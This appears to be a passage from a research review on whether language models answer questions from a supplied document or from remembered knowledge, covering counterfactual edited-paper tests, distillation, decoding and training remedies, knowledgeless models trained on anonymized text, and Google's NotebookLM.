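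Every question also comes with three other modified versions of the paper. The table shows each of them for the invented depression study and the question of how accurate the blood test was.

| Version | What changes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 81% |
| Paraphrase | New wording for the sentence with the result | 81% |
| Irrelevant insertion | Extra paragraphs from another paper on a similar topic | 81% |
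| Deletion | No mention of the result | Not enough information |
| Counterfactual | 77 patients and 64% in place of 97 and 81% | 64% |

The paraphrase and the insertion test whether a model is merely sensitive to editing. If its accuracy fell as much on those versions as on the counterfactual one, the changed fact would not explain the drop.

An edit that misses one mention of the old answer could invalidate the test. If the abstract still gave 81% while the results section gave 64%, a model that answered "81%" might still be relying on the paper. Automatic checks therefore look for remaining support for the old answer, new contradictions, and changes outside the relevant sentences. People also review every test pair before any model answers it. If a pair proves ambiguous after testing begins, Xu and colleagues discard it instead of repairing it.

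### Counterfactual accuracy and bypass

Counterfactual accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly from the edited papers. Bypass is the share of its originally correct answers that it keeps after the edit:

bypass = P(old answer on the edited paper | correct answer on the original paper).

Bypass counts all answers in its denominator, including those that match neither version, which the memorization ratio leaves out. In the example with 20 old, 50 new and 30 other answers, bypass is 20%.

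Xu and colleagues used these measures to study distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to a question about a paper. The teacher receives the same question and paper, and at each point in the student's answer it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters, and the teacher, from the same family, has 30 billion.

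The table shows the results on QASPER, along with those for two simpler kinds of training. All figures are percentages. Bypass among all questions is bypass multiplied by accuracy on the original papers.

| Training | Original | Paraphrase | Edited | Bypass | Bypass among all questions | Abstains after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 48.7 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 49.9 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 11.9 | 19.2 |
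| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4 | 51.0 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 51.9 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 18.8 | 14.4 |

Distillation raised the student's accuracy by 3.4 points on the original papers but lowered it by 5.3 points on the edited ones. The difference between these changes is 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 12.4), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy on the paraphrased papers rose almost as much as on the originals, which suggests that the loss on the edited papers comes from the changed fact rather than from editing in general.

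Bypass is easy to misread because each model's rate is based only on the questions it answered correctly from the original papers. Out of 100 questions, the untrained student answered 49 correctly from the originals and still gave about 10 of those answers after the papers were edited. The distilled student answered 52 correctly and still gave about 19. Its three additional correct answers can't by themselves explain why it repeated about nine more original answers, although the two students may have answered different questions correctly.

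Counterfactual accuracy has its own weakness, because an edit to the paper can make a wrong answer right even if the student's answer stays the same. For example, a student that always says "no" becomes correct when the evidence changes from "yes" to "no". After distillation, about 34 of the 52 originally correct answers did not persist, yet the student answered 39 questions correctly from the edited papers, so it must have got at least five of those wrong on the original. Using both measures makes this problem easier to detect.

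Even before distillation, the student declined only 22.0% of the questions after their evidence was deleted, although the instructions told it to abstain. Distillation reduced this to 14.4%. The student started as a base model, without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so its rates may be much worse than those of a finished product.

Its explanations also became less reliable. Each answer came with claims and the paragraphs meant to support them. An AI judge found support for 69.8% of the relevant claims before distillation and 57.0% afterwards. Experts who checked a separate sample found that the error rate rose by 9.8 percentage points, less than the 12.8-point rise the judge found.

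### Why imitation can weaken reliance

In ordinary training, each question comes with one paper, which supports one answer. Even if every answer is correct, a student that memorized which answer belongs to which question would match the teacher on this data as well as a student that read the evidence. Xu and colleagues prove this for questions that appear with only one document.

The teacher's uncertainty seems to matter too. In one experiment, the teacher received both the full paper and the passage containing the answer, while the student received only the paper. Training raised the student's accuracy to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and lowered bypass to 14.8%, so distillation does not have to weaken reliance on the paper.

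This solution needs someone to mark the decisive passage for every training question. The cause also remains partly unclear, because the published tables do not give the teacher's own bypass rate. The student may keep old answers because its teacher also tends to, or because the training data allowed the shortcut.

### Old answers and prior expectations

Before distillation, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when it had only the question. They then divided the questions into four groups by the strength of this preference.

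| Preference without the paper | Bypass before distillation | Bypass after distillation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 5 points |
| Second quarter | 16% | 24% | 8 points |
| Third quarter | 21% | 34% | 13 points |
| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 20 points |

When the student already favoured the original answer, it kept that answer about half the time after distillation. Larger models show a similar effect under some conditions. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first committed to its own answer, then accepted a sentence contradicting it in 95.3% of cases for obscure subjects but only 71.7% for well-known ones.

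A student may prefer the original answer without having memorized the paper. In an earlier study, small models could answer few QASPER questions without the text. The student may instead be relying on general patterns in research, such as datasets usually being in English or new methods usually improving on older ones. These patterns are also outside knowledge, but they would affect answers even about a paper published after the student was trained.

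Some of the answers counted as bypass may be ordinary misreadings. If the edit changes "yes" to "no", the only wrong yes/no answer is the old one, so a student that answers wrongly because it overlooked the relevant sentence will seem to have bypassed it. A student is much less likely to answer "81%" by accident when every mention has been changed to 64%. Separate rates for yes/no questions and numbers would help distinguish misreading from bypass, but Xu and colleagues combine them.

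*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which studies whether models disclose such conflicts, applies a stricter test for memory. It first asks the models each question without a document and keeps only the questions they answer correctly. This makes an old answer easier to attribute to outside knowledge, but it excludes weaker expectations like the one about English datasets.

### Training on both versions

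As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose training the student on both the original and the edited paper. The teacher guides the student's answers for each version, and an added penalty applies unless the student gives the answer supported by the version it is reading a clearly higher probability than the answer supported by the other.

The penalty uses a score s, which is the average logarithm of the probabilities the student assigns to an answer's tokens. A score closer to zero means a more probable answer. If D is the original paper with answer a, and D′ is the edited paper with answer a′, the penalty is

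L = max(0, m − s(a | D) + s(a′ | D)) + max(0, m − s(a′ | D′) + s(a | D′)).

The margin m is how much higher the supported answer must score than the other answer, and Xu and colleagues set it to 0.20. Here is one pair with invented scores.

| Paper | Score for "81%" | Score for "64%" | Lead of the supported answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, supports 81% | −0.50 | −1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
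| Edited, supports 64% | −0.70 | −0.90 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

With the original paper, "81%" leads by more than the margin, so there is no penalty. With the edited paper, "64%" is 0.20 behind when it should be at least 0.20 ahead, so the penalty is 0.40. The total penalty is multiplied by 0.5 and added to the usual distillation loss. If training moved the scores on the edited paper to −0.85 for "81%" and −0.60 for "64%", "64%" would lead by 0.25 and the penalty would be zero.

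A student that ignored the paper would always be penalized. Its scores for "81%" and "64%" would be the same with both versions, so if the correct answer led with one version, it would trail by the same amount with the other. The two penalties would total at least 0.40.

The next table compares this method with simpler ways of using the edited papers. The figures are percentages for the 4-billion-parameter student on QASPER.

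| Training | Original | Edited | Bypass | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Distillation, original papers | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Distillation, both versions | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers, both versions | 50.5 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 63.8 |
| Distillation, both versions and margin | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

The full method recovered 3.5 of the 5.3 points lost on edited papers and scored 0.5 points lower on the originals. It also raised correct abstention after deletion from 14.4% to 19.1%. In the group with the strongest prior preference, bypass fell from 49% to 35%.

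On its own, adding edited papers reduced bypass but didn't improve counterfactual accuracy. The student gave fewer of the old answers but no more of the new ones. The margin closed most of that gap, perhaps because it includes both answers and so lets the student learn from a direct comparison.

The repair is only partial. Before any training, the student did better on every measure in the table except accuracy on the original papers. Someone who mainly wants answers that follow the supplied paper might prefer the untrained student, even though it makes more mistakes on the original papers.

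Preparing the data also takes work, since every training question needs an edited paper that has passed the checks. To make the amount of computation comparable, Xu and colleagues gave standard distillation two separate documents for every pair their method used.

The results were similar on *PeerQA* and with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Across the four combinations, paired training recovered 54% to 66% of the lost counterfactual accuracy and kept 80% to 85% of the gain on original papers. Both students are very small, however, and the study does not show whether distillation has the same effect on the models in current products.

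The test papers contain the same kinds of edit as the training papers, so it is also unclear how well the training carries over to other kinds of conflict. Results from Longpre and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. When they added passages with swapped answers to the training data, the memorization ratio on familiar questions fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, and accuracy on unedited news passages, which the model had not trained on, rose by 4.4 points.

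### MemoReason: the same passage with everything renamed

An edited paper still has its real title, method names and surrounding results, any of which might prompt a model to recall the old answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) removed nearly all such cues by replacing the names and numbers in 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles. Questions about the Apollo program, for example, became questions about an invented space program with invented dates.

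The replacements had to preserve the logic of each passage. If 14 casualties consisted of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Dates had to stay in order, and numbers had to stay within a plausible range. A language model drafted the rules and questions, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. Nearly half of the question-answer pairs needed changes.

Each passage has 12 questions and ten invented versions. Some questions ask for a stated fact, while others need a calculation, a comparison of dates or another inference. Nine models were told to answer them using only the document. The table shows overall accuracy for six of the nine.

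| Model | Real passages | Invented versions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |

Accuracy fell for all nine models. The overall drops were small, but Claude's error rate rose by more than three quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%. On questions that needed reasoning and whose answers changed with the passage, the nine models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points.

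Tighidet and colleagues then measured how often wrong answers repeated the answer from the real passage. This Shortcut Rate ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% on the reasoning questions. They conclude that models rarely recall a stored answer instead of reasoning.

That conclusion holds up, but the rate understates how many errors repeat an old answer, because it is averaged over questions and counts a question with no errors as zero. Claude's rate was 2.0%, and it gave 325 wrong answers to the ten versions of 300 reasoning questions. Depending on how those errors were spread, about 6 to 60 of them (2% to 18%) could have been old answers. Old answers still make up at most 2.0% of all 3,000 answers for Claude, and at most 3.2% for any of the models.

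### How the two findings fit together

Xu and colleagues found old answers much more often, on about 10% of all questions before distillation and 19% afterwards. Missing cues do not seem to explain the difference. In another experiment, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates, which is closer to editing a paper. The four models they tested still had Shortcut Rates between 2.0% and 3.2%.

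The length of the documents is a more likely reason. The Wikipedia introductions are only a few paragraphs long, so the changed facts are easy to find. In a full paper, a small student may miss the edited sentence and guess a likely answer instead. The types of answer also differ. A model that subtracts two dates incorrectly could give many wrong numbers, few of which would match the old answer, whereas a wrong answer to an edited yes/no question often will.

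The models also differ. Xu and colleagues tested base models and students trained from them, while most of the models in *MemoReason* are larger and have had further training. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in *MemoReason* also gave few old answers.

Together, the results suggest that a low bypass rate does not rule out an influence from outside knowledge. A model can follow every changed fact and still read familiar material more accurately, perhaps because familiar people are easier to keep track of, or because a mistake is easier to detect when the result looks wrong. Accuracy measured on well-known texts may therefore slightly overstate a model's accuracy on an unpublished paper.

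Familiarity may not fully explain the drop, since invented names could be harder to process even without a competing memory. To separate the effects, Tighidet and colleagues tested three models on questions whose answers stayed the same. Changing only names clearly hurt one model, by 3.8 points, and changing only numbers and dates clearly hurt another, by 4.5 points. For OLMo 3 7B Think, they found no clear link between how often a passage's names appeared in the model's training data and how much accuracy fell.

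When the task is mainly to repeat supplied information, the effect can be small. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares how faithfully models turned true, fictional and false data into sentences. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness was 0.03 points lower for fictional data than for true data, and 0.05 lower for false data. With a different AI judge, the loss for false data was 0.18, so the measured effect depends partly on the judge.

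### When doubting the document is reasonable

All tests with false documents face the objection that a sensible reader might also reject the edit. Longpre and colleagues deliberately made some absurd swaps, including one that has the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven. When a name or other word replaced a number or date, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. They acknowledge that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage.

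Even edits that look harmless can be impossible. One false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's experiment named John Farrow as a director of *Breaking Bad*, a series that began decades after his death. A model that rejects this sentence may still have read it. *Task Matters* (2025) therefore deliberately varies plausibility, comparing contradictions that a person might accept with others that conflict with common sense or basic logic.

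The objection is weaker for the edits to research papers. Nobody can tell from general knowledge whether a particular experiment gained 4.2 points or 2.4, so a student has no good reason to prefer the original figure. Reversing a result is riskier. If a paper introduces a method to improve calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and the edited results show that the method makes calibration worse, the rest of the paper may make the change look like a typing error.

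Following every edit would also be a poor goal in some settings. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes models given false medical evidence, some of it dangerous. Two small models tended to accept the evidence even when their input included a warning that it was implausible. *FaithEval* would reward this behaviour, since its counterfactual test gives credit for following the text even when it contradicts world knowledge, as *FutureBench* (2026) notes. Xu and colleagues warn against treating compliance with edited documents as a general measure of trustworthiness.

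When a reader asks what a paper reports and the result looks odd, the best answer usually gives the paper's figure and adds a separate warning, such as "The paper reports 64%, which is lower than the figure I know for this study". Scoring the figure and the warning separately would give credit for both.

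## Knowledgeless language models: weakening what a model remembers

Testing a model on counterfactual documents shows how often it keeps a remembered answer, but doesn't stop it from doing so. Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewording the instruction, changing how the model picks each token, retraining it, or changing the text it first learns from. All of these methods except rewording the instruction need access to the model itself.

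### What an instruction can do

Recent large models closely follow instructions such as "use only the document" when the source contains nothing relevant. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 general-knowledge questions without supplying any facts. The models scored an F1 of 29.9 when they could use their own knowledge, but 3.5 when told to answer "using only the provided facts". When given facts about an unrelated subject, they scored 23.1 and 0.5, respectively.

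The strict prompt also made the models quote the facts they used, which may explain part of the drop. That requirement kept Canedo from measuring how much the instruction hurts performance when the model has the right facts, because the two prompts led to answers in different formats and a small change to the scoring program reversed which prompt scored higher.

When a document does contain an answer, large models may follow it readily. Four of the five models Jeripity Venkata tested followed a false one-sentence document at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain about, as long as nothing prompted them to recall their own answer.

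Smaller models respond less predictably to instructions. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, collected false passages that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had failed to follow, such as one stating that the BBC develops macOS. They tried ten instructions, from direct commands to role-play. The best one made Gemma 2 follow 99.4% of the passages it had failed to follow before, but Ho and colleagues chose it after seeing the scores. The instruction "Based on the context" ranked fifth for Llama 3.1 and last for Gemma 2.

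Forceful wording can make a model perform worse. *Task Matters* compared the instructions "Try to answer based on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral-7B did about equally well with both, but OLMo-7B did much worse with the stronger one.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to help either. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) measured the share of a response that followed from the document and found it lowest in reasoning models, though a document can support a response even if the model didn't rely on it.

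### Subtracting the answer the model gives without the paper

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which changes how the model picks each token. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the document and once without it. A program then combines the two scores:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it.

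The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a model remembers the 81% from the invented depression study, but the reader supplies the edited paper, which reports 64%. The table uses a = 0.5 and treats each figure as a single token.

| Answer | Score with the paper | Score without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "81%" (remembered) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.10 |
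| "64%" (in the paper) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |

The adjustment changes the model's preferred answer from "81%" under ordinary decoding to "64%". If these were the only two options, the probability of "64%" would rise from 40% to 66%.

Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for passages with swapped answers. LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, gave the passage's answer to 37.7% of the questions, up from 9.6%. It also improved on the unedited passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on those questions, gained 4 points on the swapped passages but lost 3 on the unedited ones.

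The formula can lead to a wrong answer when the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose the paper is unedited and "81%" scores 3.0 both with and without it, so its adjusted score is also 3.0. The paper also mentions 97 patients, which raises the score of the wrong answer "97%" from 1.0 without the paper to 2.6 with it. The adjusted score of "97%" is 1.5 × 2.6 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.4, so the model now gives the wrong answer. The formula raises the scores of answers that the document made more likely, even if the right answer was already likely without it.

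*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a case in which a model correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, both with and without a passage that named him. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. *AdaCAD* (2024) reports that, in a test without conflicts between the passage and the model's memory, context-aware decoding reduced accuracy by about 24% relative to ordinary decoding. AdaCAD's own version avoided nearly all of that loss by increasing the weight *a* only when the scores with and without the passage disagree more.

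Tao and Agrawal's solution is to use the scores computed without the document when both sets of scores agree and the model is confident. This suits a general assistant better than one restricted to a source. In one example, the question is when the United States normalized relations with China, and the passage mentions only an announcement in 1978. Their method gives the true date, January 1, 1979, which the model must have remembered, whereas a model restricted to the passage should have declined to answer.

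Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token it writes, although the run without the paper has much less text to process. It also needs the model's token scores. Tao and Agrawal couldn't apply it to GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface didn't provide those scores, so most people who use commercial chatbots can't use it either.

### Training a model to prefer the document

A developer can instead train the model to follow documents. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built ConFiQA, a set of questions with passages in which they had changed one or more facts. For each question, they wrote a "faithful" answer that followed the passage and a "stubborn" one that followed the real facts. They then trained models to prefer the faithful answer, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

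Let F and S be the probabilities the model gives to the faithful and stubborn answers, and F₀ and S₀ their values before training. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(F/F₀) − log(S/S₀)]).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles F and halves S, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

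The next table gives the percentage of single-fact questions on which each model followed the edited passage. The prompt in the third column presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to follow it.

| Model | Unchanged | Opinion prompt | Trained on faithful answers only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
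| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Showing the models only faithful answers barely changed them, but showing them both answers changed them a lot. Their scores on TruthfulQA, which they answered without documents, changed by little more than 2 points.

These results don't show how the trained models treat an unedited paper. In every training pair the remembered answer was wrong, so a model could have learned simply to avoid what it remembers. Training on both versions of a paper, as Xu and colleagues do, would penalize that shortcut. Every training passage also contained an answer, so nothing taught the models to decline to answer. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method much in normal retrieval settings.

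### Reading and adjusting the network's internal activity

Other methods work on the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents ProbeRAG, a system that uses a small classifier, or probe, to detect when a statement conflicts with what the model remembers.

GPT-4o first splits the document into single statements, and a search keeps those most similar to the question. The model processes each statement, and a probe uses the model's activations to mark any statement that seems to conflict with its memory. The model, which has been trained to pay more attention to marked statements, then answers the question. The probe was right for 97% to 98% of statements like those it was trained on, and for 80% to 89% on other question sets.

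The same study compares ProbeRAG with several earlier methods. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the edited text on ConFiQA's single-fact questions and on FaithEval's school science questions, which come with false evidence.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, ConFiQA | Llama 3.1 8B, *FaithEval* | Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | Qwen3-8B, *FaithEval* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | 49.0 | 53.1 | 64.2 | 23.8 |
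| Opinion prompt | 67.4 | 15.1 | 69.2 | 13.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 28.7 |
| *AdaCAD* | 48.1 | 47.7 | 68.3 | 58.2 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 53.7 | 63.9 | 24.0 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 64.4 | 94.3 | 61.6 |

None of the earlier methods in the table improved all four scores, but two others in the study did: CANOE, which rewards faithful answers during training, and ParamMute, which suppresses parts of the network linked to unfaithful answers. Context-DPO added 28 points for Llama on ConFiQA but nothing for Qwen. The opinion prompt raised scores on ConFiQA but lowered them on *FaithEval*, though some of that drop may come from wording, since exact-match scoring rejects correct answers that are phrased differently. ProbeRAG was trained on other ConFiQA questions, so its *FaithEval* results are better evidence of how well it generalizes.

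ProbeRAG's search step could discard evidence needed to answer a question about a research paper, as any retrieval step can. The probe also has nothing to detect if the model has no memory of the result, but the model is then less likely to give an old answer.

In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) adjust the output of the network's feed-forward layers, where earlier research located much of its factual knowledge. They leave the model itself unchanged and add a small control to each of these layers that multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 2. The number depends on the text so far and starts at 1, which has no effect. They train the controls by rewarding final answers that match a reference.

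SPARK raised Qwen3-1.7B's average F1 on six ordinary question sets from 56.0 to 67.0, but raised Qwen3-8B's only from 75.1 to 75.9. On ConFiQA, the larger model's exact-match scores rose from 18–27% to 21–30%. Li and colleagues report 27.2% for the unmodified Qwen3-8B on the single-fact questions, while *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports 64.2%. Different prompts or answer formats probably explain the gap, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

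SPARK also has a different goal from source-restricted answering. Its controls can make the model rely more on remembered facts when the documents are poor, and its reward doesn't penalize a correct answer that came from memory.

### Training on text without names

All these methods start with a model that has already learned many facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch on text with most names removed, so that the models would learn language but few facts about particular people, places or things.

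A program finds the names in each document and replaces them with placeholders. For example, "Barack Obama was born in" becomes "PERSON74 was born in". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, but PERSON74 is someone else in another document, so the model can't collect facts about Obama. The program also replaces the names of organizations, products, events, laws and languages, but keeps numbers and dates because the text would be hard to understand without them.

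The procedure missed 10% to 13% of names in the team's check of 50 documents. It also doesn't recognize when two names refer to the same person, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different placeholders. A description such as "the 44th President" can still identify him.

When someone uses the finished model, the program replaces the names in the question and document with placeholders, the model answers using the placeholders, and the program puts the real names back.

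For each knowledgeless model, Cohen and colleagues also trained an ordinary model of the same design on the same amount of text. They then trained both further on examples from each test. The table shows the accuracy of the largest pair, which have 3 billion parameters each. In LAMA, the model fills in a missing word in a factual statement. SQuAD and Natural Questions are question sets based on Wikipedia, and HaluBench tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations.

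| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| LAMA, with a document | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with a document | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| Natural Questions, with a document | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| HaluBench, with a document | 67.7% | 75.8% |

Giving the ordinary model the document raised its accuracy on LAMA by only 6.5 points, so most of its correct answers could have come from memory. The knowledgeless model could answer hardly anything without the document, so nearly all of its correct answers must have depended on it. A correct answer from a knowledgeless model is therefore good evidence that it relied on the document, which is the method's main advantage for source-restricted answering.

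However, the closed-book scores understate how much the model has learned. Once names are replaced, a question such as where PERSON74 was born is almost impossible to answer, whatever the model has learned. The model can still retain facts that don't involve names. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the knowledgeless model scored 78.5% and the ordinary one 72.3%. When answering a question about the depression study, a knowledgeless model could still add from its training that antidepressants usually take several weeks to work.

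### Does forgetting make a model a better reader?

Cohen and colleagues attribute the better results with documents to the loss of remembered facts. Their other experiments, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, suggest this is only part of the explanation.

| Training | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with a document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 34.1% | 43.1% |
| Half of the names replaced | 20.9% | 44.5% |
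| Ordinary text, then text without names | 28.5% | 46.8% |
| All detected names replaced from the start | 2.9% | 48.1% |

The model that switched to anonymized text partway through training still remembered most of its facts but achieved about three quarters of the gain in reading. The model trained with half the names replaced remembered fewer facts but also read less well. Average scores with a document are about 7.5 points lower than the study's main results imply for the same model, but the gap between ordinary and knowledgeless training is 5 points in both.

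Practice with placeholders may help regardless of what the model forgets, because the model has to work out who PERSON74 is from the surrounding text. Placeholders may also make the test easier, because copying one reserved token is simpler than reproducing a name made of several tokens. Giving an ordinary model the same anonymized questions and documents would help separate these explanations, but Cohen and colleagues don't report doing this.

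The continued-training experiment also suggests that developers can't easily make an existing model forget. Removing names from later training text lowered closed-book accuracy by less than 6 points.

### Confidence and abstention

The knowledgeless models were also better calibrated. Cohen and colleagues used the probability of an answer's first token as the model's confidence. Among the models trained on the most text, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.6 percentage points for the knowledgeless version and 10.4 for the ordinary version.

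They also taught both kinds of model to abstain. They split the training examples into two sets, trained each model on one, tested it on the other, and replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer". After more training on these corrected examples, the 3-billion-parameter knowledgeless model was right in 75.8% of the answers it gave on LAMA, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary model. Recall was similar, at 30.7% and 29.9%. If recall means the share of all questions answered correctly, the outcomes per 100 questions were as follows.

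| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 24 | 46 |
| Knowledgeless | 31 | 10 | 59 |

The knowledgeless model gave less than half as many wrong answers without losing any right ones. It also gave fewer unsupported answers when it could search Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, the rate was 13.2%, compared with 21.5%.

Other results on abstention are harder to interpret. With passages from a fixed Wikipedia search, knowledgeless models declined more often than ordinary models (19% compared with 11% on Natural Questions), but the study doesn't separate correct refusals from wrong ones. When the search had missed the reference passage, the knowledgeless models scored an F1 of 62.7, compared with 54.3 for the ordinary models. Cohen and colleagues see the higher score as robustness to poor evidence. Other retrieved passages may have contained the answer, but if none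 did, a model restricted to its sources should have declined.

### Could such a model read a research paper?

Cohen and colleagues did not test their models on research papers. The models were also very small, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may not persist with trillions of tokens. The models also needed extra training for each test, so they were far from assistants that could answer any question about a paper.

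Research papers assume a lot of knowledge. A knowledgeless model would know ordinary words such as "placebo" and "depression", but might see a placeholder instead of "HAM-D". Suppose the invented study counts patients as recovered if they score 7 or less on the HAM-D, without explaining that lower scores mean milder depression. The model could then easily mistake a falling score for a sign that patients were getting worse. If the paper also used the scale's full name, the program might give it a second placeholder, and the model would have to work out that both meant the same scale.

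Knowing less would sometimes help a model stick to the paper. For example, if an ordinary model is asked what language a dataset is in, it might guess "English" because the paper mentions the *Wall Street Journal*. A knowledgeless model would see only a placeholder for the newspaper, so it would have less reason to guess.

Removing names may also suppress less of what a model remembers about research than the LAMA scores suggest, because many findings can be stated without names. The sentence "a blood test in week two correctly predicted recovery for 97 of 120 patients" contains only ordinary words and numbers, so the program would leave it unchanged and the model could memorize it. A closed-book test on published findings would show how often models memorize such sentences.

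Replacing the names in a paper before giving it to an ordinary model might be cheaper than weakening what the model remembers. Models did almost as well on Tighidet and colleagues' renamed passages as on the real ones, but those passages were short and their numbers had been changed too. Readers of a research paper would probably want to keep its numbers, and a model might recognize the study from a figure like "97 of 120 patients".

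## NotebookLM: a source-restricted assistant in use

Most people who ask a model about a paper use a finished product, so they can't retrain the model or change how it selects words. NotebookLM is Google's assistant for answering questions about documents the user supplies. Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, reports more than 30 million users. Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July 2026, but the studies of it use the old name.

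### What Google promises

A user creates a notebook and adds sources to it, such as PDFs, web pages or recordings. Each source can have up to 500,000 words, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, so even a long research paper fits. If the notebook contains many sources, the system first retrieves the most relevant passages and then writes an answer from them, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. Google's *Chat in NotebookLM* says the search explores the sources from several angles and goes beyond the user's wording, which should help when the evidence shares few words with the question.

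Answers come with citations. Hovering over a citation shows the quoted text, and clicking it opens the source at that passage. If a source is very short, the citation refers to the whole document instead. Google also says that if the sources don't contain the answer, NotebookLM "won't provide a response".

In March 2026, Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM* stated that chat responses "only use data from your sources". The current version, *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, repeats this but also says the chat can search the web "with or without sources".

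The web search came with an update in June 2026. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026), in *Do better research with NotebookLM*, announced that the assistant would run on Gemini 3.5, write and run code, and use Google Search to find new sources for a notebook. They emphasize that users still choose which sources to add. But even if the assistant used only documents the user approved, its answers could go beyond the original paper. Suppose the assistant finds the later trial of the blood test and the user adds it to the notebook. The answer "74%" then has a source in the notebook, although the original paper doesn't support it.

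The same notebook opens in the Gemini app, where chats can include web searches and any other Gemini tool, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*. Someone who wants answers from one paper can select only that source before asking. The help page doesn't say whether this prevents web searches, so it is still worth checking that every citation leads to the paper.

### Google's own evaluation

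Google evaluated the June update by comparing its answers side by side with those of the system it replaced. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat report that the new version won more than 65% of comparisons on average across five categories. It won 69.9% for analysing large documents and 78.2% for web research. The category closest to faithfulness is "Accuracy & Quality", which combines correctness, relevance and groundedness. Groundedness here means that the user's sources support the answer, so it doesn't measure whether the model relied on those sources to produce it.

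A win rate doesn't measure how often answers contain unsupported claims. If both versions added an unsupported claim to 13 of every 100 answers, the new one could still win most comparisons by writing more relevant answers. The announcement doesn't give a separate result for groundedness, the number of queries, or any information about who judged the answers.

### Three assistants and 300 documents about TikTok

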